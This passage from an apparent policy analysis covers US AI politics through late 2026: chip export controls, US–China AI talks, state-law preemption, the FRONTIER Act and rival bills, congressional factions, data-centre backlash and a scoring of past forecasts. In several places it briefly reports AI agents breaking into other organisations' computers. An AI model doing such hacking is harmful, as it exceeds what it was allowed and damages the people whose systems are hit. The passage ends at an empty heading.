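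The companies also divide differently. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. Anthropic therefore has Republican allies on chips who may not support its proposals for oversight. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for those proposals outside the company.

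The Trump administration has been on both sides. In May 2026 it granted licences to sell H200 chips in China, but in November it closed a gap in the rules that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that losing access to overseas chips entirely would double the time between Moonshot's major releases to a year or more.

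That would be a delay of about six months per release, longer than Amodei's proposed wait. If the sources are right, the delay supports his claim that controls could offset the time lost to oversight, though Moonshot is only one company and the rule may not cut off its access completely. The administration could also withdraw the rule, which is one reason some senators want a statute to cover remote access.

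### The defence bill in December 2026

In July, legislators moved to add three of the bills, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By September, Senate Republicans had agreed to include them in a package of amendments, but the defence bill was postponed until after the election.

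A scandal at Nvidia then helped the bills' supporters. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was out of his post for a time in November amid allegations of spying, and returned after Trump vouched for him. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that members of both parties wanted tighter limits. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also favored tighter limits and accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

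On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. Scott had let the chip measures proceed, but neither OpenAI's break-ins nor the September alarm had led a gatekeeper to do the same for frontier oversight.

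Other factors probably contributed besides the scandal. The bills were already in the Senate's package when the scandal broke. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them. Nvidia's resistance may have weakened too. At a hearing on the day of Scott's announcement, Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now said he supported it.

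Neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill by then, and The Washington Sun reported that legislators were still seeking Trump's approval. The sponsors are in a stronger position now that the committee chairs have agreed, but they also came close in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act at this stage.

### Do voters accept the trade-off?

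Change Research, a polling company that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz, its head of product, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to oppose regulation, but more of them supported it than opposed it. His summary names no outside sponsor. It also omits the exact question and the percentages for each party, so readers can't tell how large the Republican margin was.

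In the company's March 2025 survey, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents favoured stricter rules even if they made American companies "less competitive globally". Swartz makes a weaker claim about Republican support in 2026, perhaps because some Republicans changed their minds or because mentioning China made the trade-off less attractive. The 2025 survey also found majority support for slowing China's AI development. Many voters therefore seem to want both domestic rules and limits on China, the combination that Amodei proposes.

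The Ronald Reagan Institute, a conservative foundation, asked about chips in two ways in its 2026 survey, and the results show how much wording can matter. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports them.

| Question about chips | For limits on China | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should trade policy put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI ahead of letting American firms sell abroad? | 64% | 24% |
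| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | 57% | 36% |

The margin fell from 40 points to 21 when the question mentioned a policy instead of a military threat. Banks later said that over 60 per cent of Americans believed the country shouldn't send China its best chips. That matches the result for the question about priorities, but the figure for the question about chip sales was 57 per cent.

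Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the polls also differ in date and sample. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a randomised experiment from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Participants read a nationalist argument about competing with China, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. They then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. On average they weakly agreed with both. The arguments had little effect, except that the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment.

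The experiment is a poor guide to opinion on oversight in 2026 because it concerned military spending and took place long before ChatGPT. A pollster could update it by asking everyone about the same audit rule and showing half of them, chosen at random, Trump and Cruz's argument that such rules might help China take the lead.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Trump arrived at the first meeting opposed to new limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

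The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that neither government had defined which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

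The November meeting produced broader claims and less in writing.

| Subject | What officials said | What the governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both announced it in September | Both texts include it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both announced it in September | Both texts include it, without defining an incident |
| Shared guardrails | Trump said in November that the leaders had agreed some were needed | China's account has Xi calling for coordination on AI risks, but no agreed rules |
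| Humans in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the leaders had agreed on this | Nothing, according to Voice of America |

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military pledge. A forecaster should therefore treat the incident channel as a real but vague commitment and the military pledge as a statement by one side.

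The talks could in principle help a Republican who wants oversight. If the president is discussing AI's dangers with Xi, they are harder to dismiss as a Democratic invention or a "hoax", as Trump did earlier in September. A senator could also argue that incident reporting is a practical necessity, since the government can't warn China about an American incident that no company has reported.

There is little sign that Republicans have used either argument. Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents four days after the governments announced the channel, and most of the other Republicans there still stressed competition with China. The Republicans who spoke for guardrails had other reasons or had already supported them. Moran, for example, is helping to launch a House caucus on AI safety, but he had already sponsored a shutdown bill in July.

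Trump's message was also mixed. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, but conceded that the technology had harmful elements, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A Republican could cite the same meeting for or against guardrails. The talks also give opponents a new argument for delay, that Congress should not bind American companies until China accepts the same limits.

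### If the talks collapse or China takes the lead

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the US-China relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If Congress passes the chip bills around then, the success of the argument for chip curbs could weaken the argument for talks with Beijing. Beijing might walk away from the AI dialogue in protest, or it might take the talks more seriously, as Salib's plan assumes.

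A collapse would hurt the case for an agreement most, at least in the short term. It would help supporters of export controls, because the administration would have less reason to avoid offending Beijing. Opponents of domestic rules could say that China had refused limits, so the United States should refuse them too. Only the first half of Amodei's argument would gain support, since Republicans who agreed to restrict chips could still reject oversight at home.

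A Chinese lead would be harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, while members of both parties urged tighter chip controls. The release strengthened both the argument for competing harder and the argument for restricting chip exports, and a larger shock would probably do the same.

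Critics of regulation would also have to explain how the United States lost its lead without a strict federal AI law, although they could blame the states. Supporters of chip controls would have to explain why the controls had not worked, and would probably point to smuggling, rented chips and distillation (training one model on another's answers). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was already blaming unauthorised distillation for China's progress.

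Amodei's case for oversight would be weakest if the United States had no lead over China, because it relies on using some of that lead to slow down. An agreement to slow down would then appeal more to Washington and possibly less to Beijing, which might refuse. But the United States and its allies might still control the best chips and chipmaking machines, which would give them something to bargain with even if their models were behind.

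## Bills and factions in Congress at the end of 2026

Legislators who vote together on chip exports often disagree on bills that cover American developers. Preemption, a federal limit on state AI laws, has divided them more often than any safety rule. Since May 2025, its supporters have pursued it through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a bipartisan safety bill, but Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026.

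### From the 99–1 vote to an executive order

The House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws 215–214 in May 2025, as part of the tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn first agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the ban. The Senate struck it 99–1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Cruz and others joined the majority once they had lost, so Blackburn's reversal is more informative than the tally.

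Trump wanted Congress to try again to pass a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill that autumn, but Republican negotiators left it out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they had persuaded him to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill to attach the ban to.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal statute that would. The statute was to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI.

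### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor preemption with him. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Obernolte accepted compulsory audits and incident reports, and in return Trahan accepted a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

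They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, with two more members from each party. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preempting the states a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

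People also disagreed about which laws the freeze covered. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, noted that no existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expected courts to apply it to more than frontier safety laws. He thought the draft as written would do more harm than good. But he predicted that most of the AI safety community would support or tolerate a version that displaced only the state laws its own rules replaced.

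On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill built from the draft's rules for frontier developers. The June draft had 45 sections, including many on education and jobs, and the new bill had nine. The table compares the two using summaries from Trahan's office.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
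| Who needs an outside judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | The same companies | Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Federal power to restrict a model | Court injunctions for violations | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days if catastrophe is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting breaches of federal AI law | None listed |
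| State laws displaced | Those targeting AI development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date listed |

The new preemption clause covers fewer state laws than the old one, but it may cover them permanently. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

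Bullock's prediction was partly right. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause but backed the bill after the clause was narrowed, according to *ICYMI*, published by Lori Trahan's office. In the office's *What They're Saying*, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, so if preemption took effect at once, developers might face neither state nor federal duties during that time. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of how most safety groups reacted.

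In November, Trahan revised the proposal to make the federal rules a floor. This removes the main Democratic objection, but also what Obernolte had sought from a Democratic partner. The three Republicans who sponsored the July bill may not support the November version.

Some advocates of strict oversight accept a federal ceiling because they doubt the states can oversee developers effectively. Bullock says Illinois's audit law lets developers pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors may therefore compete for business by being lenient. A company can satisfy California's law with a vague safety framework, as he says Elon Musk's xAI has done, whereas the federal Commerce Department could set a minimum standard. But that would help only if the department's leaders wanted to enforce it, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick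 has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

Carson replies that states have protected the public while Congress stalled. A federal floor would allow both federal expertise and state action, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

The states have also kept legislating. California recently enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The July bill's ceiling on state rules covers independent verification, so it might displace this law too.

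### Rival proposals and who would do the testing

The table lists the other main proposals. Several are drafts or frameworks, which commit their sponsors to less than a bill does.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers must take part in Energy Department testing before releasing an advanced model |
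| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes several safeguards |
| Kill-switch bill, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut models down, and government can order it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Optional testing before release |
| Superintelligence ban, autumn 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No superintelligence, and a new federal agency for advanced AI |
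| Liability bill, October 2026 | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Developers and operators pay for hacking by their agents |
| Catastrophic-risk framework, October 2026 | Cantwell (D) | Federal measures against catastrophic AI risks |

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, have also outlined a SAFE AI Act. Blackburn has proposed a national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups with the broader proposals.

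Supporters of testing disagree about who should do it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government would run the tests. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rules. Cantwell also wants government to lead, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* she argues for using the national laboratories and experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security.

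The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors that the government licenses and the developer hires. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that competing auditors can adapt faster than fixed rules. One objection is that developers choose and pay the auditors. The sponsors evidently share some of this concern, because the bill also requires an annual report to Congress on the auditors' independence from the industry.

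Business-minded Republicans may resist government testing because it needs more public staff and gives officials access to valuable secrets, while populists may find private auditing harder to accept. Two members who both support "mandatory testing" can therefore still vote against each other's bills.

### A select committee, a joint committee or neither

Ted Lieu's proposed select committee would be the easiest new committee to create, because the House can set one up by majority vote without the Senate or the president. But it might not be able to send bills to the floor. The House's select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can only investigate and make recommendations.

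Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Newsweek reports. That committee, created in 1946, could send bills to both chambers, a power joint committees rarely have. It built up expertise, but Baumgartner and Jones describe it as sympathetic to the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A similar committee for AI could speed up legislation or give developers a single group of legislators to win over.

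Existing committees have reasons to resist giving AI oversight to another body. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to chair, would lose influence. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland tried to avoid this conflict by proposing a joint committee and a stronger role for existing committees. He also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers.

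Van Hollen made AI central to his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*), but Schumer won the vote on 1 December. The result gives little evidence of Democrats' views on AI, because senators voted in secret and the contest was also about Schumer himself. PBS News' *Schumer and Van Hollen face off in secret vote* (2026) notes that progressive groups backing Van Hollen had called for Schumer's removal. Schumer also has a record on AI, having led a bipartisan group of four senators in 2023 and 2024 that produced a policy roadmap but no comprehensive bill.

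George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Unlike a committee, a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills, but it can help members find cosponsors and agree on text. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice", which puts the caucus at odds with supporters of a pause.

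It also has competition. Solender reported that in September, Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, and that this caucus also wanted to start work on a federal framework.

### Data centres and local opposition

Voters have had more direct influence over data centres than over any frontier AI bill. CNBC counted 41 local data centre measures on ballots in ten states on 3 November, as cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres also helped Democrats in key races.

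The issue divides both parties. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes a campaign by Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, to extend it. On the right, Humans First, a group chaired by a Tea Party veteran, has organised protests against data centres. The group claims to speak for Trump's base, but sources familiar with the administration told Axios that it had no influence there, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left.

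Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are trying to connect this anger to AI safety. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), their bill would stop construction until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before release and ensures that workers share the gains and local communities approve each site. If the bill passed, developers would have a strong reason to accept model testing, since they could not expand without it.

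Many local opponents of data centres would be satisfied if the facility were built somewhere else. A town that blocks one does not reduce the country's computing power if the company builds in the next county, and the town's vote shows nothing about its residents' views on model audits. The ballot results are good evidence that candidates can gain by opposing data centres, but they should raise the estimated chance of frontier AI oversight only slightly.

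### What each faction would trade

Populist Republicans want to restrain technology companies, protect children and, in most cases, keep state laws. Some will bargain over those laws. Blackburn led the fight against the 2025 ban, but by June 2026 she was discussing support for some preemption in return for her online safety bill. Hawley is willing to give a federal department power over developers, so he seems to distrust the companies more than the department.

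Business-minded Republicans want one set of national rules, and Obernolte has shown that at least some will accept audits to get it. The White House has not publicly offered that trade. In June it set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. According to Bullock, it used export controls later that month to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a new model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The administration is willing to restrain a developer when it can choose the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, which would be subject to court review. That limit on the president's discretion gives the White House a reason to oppose the bill, even if it also barred stricter state rules.

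Security-minded members of both parties agree on chip controls but have no shared position on domestic rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act partly because she thinks guardrails help the country stay ahead of its adversaries. Slotkin has gone much further and called for a pause.

Many Democrats who defend state laws would accept a strong enough federal standard. Cantwell said in March that she was "committed" to developing one, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Even Carson, who strongly opposed the June draft, has called preemption a natural part of a comprehensive federal approach. Supporters of a pause have less to offer in a negotiation, because a milder bill could reduce the pressure for a pause.

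In the table, "split" means that members of the faction are on record on both sides or differ over how far to go. "Unknown" means that no dated source establishes the faction's position.

| Faction | Federal ceiling | Compulsory tests or audits | Pause on advanced AI | Stricter chip controls | Data centre limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist Republicans | Split (Politico, 2026; Axios, June 2026) | Support (Solender, September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Split (Axios, 2026) |
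| Business-minded Republicans and the White House | Support (executive order, December 2025; Jay Obernolte's office, July 2026) | Split (Jay Obernolte's office, July 2026; Kight, September 2026) | Oppose (Solender, September 2026) | Split (H200 licences, May 2026; data centre rule, November 2026) | Oppose (Axios, 2026) |
| Security-minded members | Unknown | Split (Jay Obernolte's office, July 2026; Roll Call, September 2026) | Unknown | Support (House committee votes, January and March 2026) | Unknown |
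| Democrats protecting state law | Oppose (Tech Times, June 2026) | Support (Kight, September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Split (Axios, 2026) |
| Democrats seeking a pause | Unknown | Support (Steptoe, August 2026) | Support (Newsweek, December 2026) | Support (Steptoe, August 2026) | Support (Steptoe, August 2026) |
| Local opponents of data centres | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Support (Political Wire, November 2026) |

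Some cells in the table reflect the positions of only one or two prominent members, so the table is a better guide to who might negotiate than to how many would vote yes. Among Democrats seeking a pause, support for chip controls comes from an unusual proposal by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable safeguards, which could include allies as well as China.

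### Agreement on a measure, disagreement on preemption

Some members of Congress who agree on federal AI oversight disagree about overriding state laws, most clearly Obernolte and Trahan. Their bills contain the same rules on audits, incident reports and emergency orders, but the November version of hers keeps the stricter state laws that his would override. Obernolte and Hawley both want mandatory outside scrutiny of the most capable models, but Obernolte supported the 2025 ban on state AI laws and Hawley opposed it. Cantwell and Cruz both want federal action on catastrophic risks, but Cruz backed the ban and Cantwell helped remove it.

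Supporters of preemption may disagree on other parts of AI oversight. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act partly to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork", a concern he shares with the White House. But he wants binding rules for developers, while the administration's reviews are voluntary.

Democrats who protect state law and populist Republicans come closest to agreeing on both testing and preemption. In the new Senate, a testing bill that left state laws alone could overcome a filibuster with all 56 Democrats and four populist Republicans. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans, so the sponsors would probably need some business-minded ones, who would want the bill to preempt state laws in return.

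## Forecasts already made, and forecasts for 2027 and 2028

People have published forecasts about the politics of AI for several years, and enough time has passed to check some of them. A failed forecast may have been wrong about which side a party would take, when it would act, or which dispute would matter. Separating these errors is useful because a forecaster who misjudges timing can still predict well who will join a coalition.

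### Would AI divide the parties along the usual lines?

One prediction from 2025 was that AI would fit into the existing conflict between left and right. Educated professionals, who lean Democratic, would turn against a technology that threatened their jobs, while business owners and manual workers would welcome it. Some AI safety advocates feared that one party would reject safety measures altogether. Neither forecast named a date or a threshold, so it is hard to say what would have disproved it.

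*The Politics of AI* tests part of the reasoning about jobs with Gallup's surveys of workers. In early 2026, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work, but the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education. Democrats tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI, as the prediction assumed, but so far that exposure has gone with more use of AI, not less. This weakens the reasoning but doesn't refute the prediction, because people can use AI at work and still want strict rules for it.

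*How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (Schneier on Security, 2025), described "natural positions" for the two parties. Republicans would doubt the need for any regulation, and Democrats would stress consumer protection and the danger of corporate power. Five months later, their *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that Trump's order against state AI laws had upset this pattern because it served technology companies at the expense of his populist supporters.

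Events in the states fit the March essay better. In June, Fortune reported that Illinois's frontier AI bill had drawn nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans, despite Trump's threats. The bill's passage also contradicts the essay's claim that Trump's order had "neutered" the states. The October essay seems to fit Congress better, because the alarm of September 2026 came mostly from Democrats and most Republicans at Josh Hawley's hearing stayed close to Trump's position. Predictions of party conflict were therefore roughly right about national leaders but wrong about many state legislators, mainly because they treated Republicans as one bloc.

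In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* avoided that error by predicting resistance from populists in both parties. Within weeks, Republican negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill, but Trump then signed his order.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, told Pethokoukis (2025) in *The political economy of AI* that Democrats could turn against AI after job losses or a visible harm, and that the alliance between the technology industry and the right was strong for the time being. He was right about the Democrats' direction. Their calls for urgent action in September 2026 followed a researcher's warning and reports of break-ins by AI agents, which are closer to a visible harm than to job losses. But he deserves only limited credit, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

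### Leicht's timetable for 2026

Leicht was more specific in January 2026, when he published *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*. He expected deadlock until the midterms, then a short window for legislation early in the new Congress. The window would close once presidential candidates found it more useful to campaign on AI than to settle the argument.

| Leicht's prediction | Precise enough to check? | Result by early December 2026 |
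|---|---|---|
| Congress does little on AI before the midterms | Yes | Correct |
| Supporters of preemption try to attach it to a child-safety bill | Yes | Correct, since the White House discussed this with Marsha Blackburn |
| Democrats wait for better terms in the next Congress | Roughly | Mostly correct, though Lori Trahan negotiated a deal |
| Alex Bores loses his primary in New York | Yes | Correct |
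| Both parties want to pass something in early 2027 | Roughly | Too early to judge |
| The presidential primaries close the window from about late 2027 | Roughly | Too early to judge |

Leicht predicted the timing of policy well for Congress but less well for the rest of government. He expected lawsuits over Trump's order and "not much else" in policy before the midterms, but Illinois enacted compulsory audits and the White House set up voluntary reviews of new models. He also based his forecast about Bores on the usual odds for one candidate in a crowded field. That was sound reasoning, but those odds gave him no basis for predicting that the winner would also support AI regulation.

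In August, Leicht told ChinaTalk that the midterms might still be "fairly quiet" on AI, because politicians were waiting to see which way opinion moved. He underestimated how vocal politicians would be about AI, though not how much they would do about it. Within weeks, dozens of members of Congress were demanding action, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), published by Lawfare, judges that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue.

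### Data centres, jobs and rogue agents

Forecasters were least accurate about which dispute would matter. Sanders and Schneier expected AI to become a wedge issue in the midterms and suggested that local opposition to data centres "could divide the MAGA coalition". Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, found in August that the backlash had made politicians in both parties sceptical of AI. The backlash has divided Republicans in Congress less than preemption has.

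State of AI's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* records a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway "certain" elections in 2026. It is supported by reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. But it is hard to prove what swayed a race, and with so many contests, an example was likely to turn up. A prediction that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws was easier to check, because an order is a public document. State of AI confirms that he signed one, but how the courts will treat it is still uncertain.

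Leicht's January essay and Sanders and Schneier's March essay covered jobs, children and data centres. Neither mentioned AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, which became central to the debate in Congress that autumn. A forecast for 2027 should leave some probability for a dispute that nobody has yet identified.

### What markets and tournaments predicted

Forecasting questions are easier to check than essays. An instructive example is Gavin Newsom's decision on SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI bill. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from that year, compares a market price near 50 per cent with his 15 per cent base rate for vetoes. On 20 September, Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77 per cent chance of a veto.

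He vetoed the bill nine days later. The 15 per cent forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.25 for 50 per cent and 0.05 for 77 per cent. The base rate failed because it came from ordinary bills, which rarely face national opposition from an industry. Newsom's general attitude to AI rules would not have helped predict the veto either, since MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that he signed 18 other AI bills that year.

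The next table covers federal questions. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Kalshi's price comes from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and Polymarket's prices come from the tracking site Orrery and Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026). On Metaculus, 820 people made forecasts for *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

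| Question | Probability and date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law substantively regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative: 1%, at close | Did not happen |
| Federal law preempting state AI laws by 3 January 2027 | Manifold: 38%, November 2025; 24%, March 2026 | Not enacted |
| Federal law restricting language-model products by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi: 32%, March 2026 | No clear case |
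| Federal AI safety law in 2026 | Polymarket: about 30%, mid-May; 13%, 30 May | Not enacted |
| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Manifold: 26%, 9 May; Metaculus: 21%, July | No clear case |

The RAND forecast was accurate but not very informative, because Congress had almost no time left to act by the time the question closed. The questions for 2026 remain open for a few more weeks. If they all resolve as "no", the traders will have overestimated federal action several times, but these mistakes would not be independent because all the questions concern the same government in the same period.

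The prices also moved a lot on little trading. Polymarket's contract lost more than half its value in about two weeks, but its total trading volume by 30 May was only about $99,000, so a few traders could have caused much of the fall. On Manifold, one automated trader raised its estimate from 12 to 45 per cent after the White House said in May that it was studying compulsory vetting of new models. The reviews the White House set up in June were voluntary, so they did not meet the question's criteria.

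Forecasting questions with similar titles can have different resolution criteria. A law that only required incident reports would satisfy Metaculus's criteria but apparently not Kalshi's, which require limits on creating, training, using or trading language-model products.

Traders on one Manifold market bet on which kinds of AI regulation Congress would pass by January 2027. In April 2025, the market put the probability at 77 per cent for limits on deepfakes, 47 per cent for greater liability and 13 per cent for limits on the largest models. That ranking is consistent with events so far, since the Take It Down Act became law the next month and Congress has passed neither of the others. By October, when only about 20 people had traded, the probability for deepfake limits had fallen to 43 per cent, perhaps because traders doubted that the new law met the market's criteria.

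The largest forecasting error may have been about control of the Senate rather than AI. In spring 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported market odds of about 80 per cent that Democrats would win the House and 20 to 40 per cent that they would win the Senate, so anyone forecasting AI coalitions for 2027 would reasonably have planned for a Republican Senate.

### A starting estimate for the next Congress

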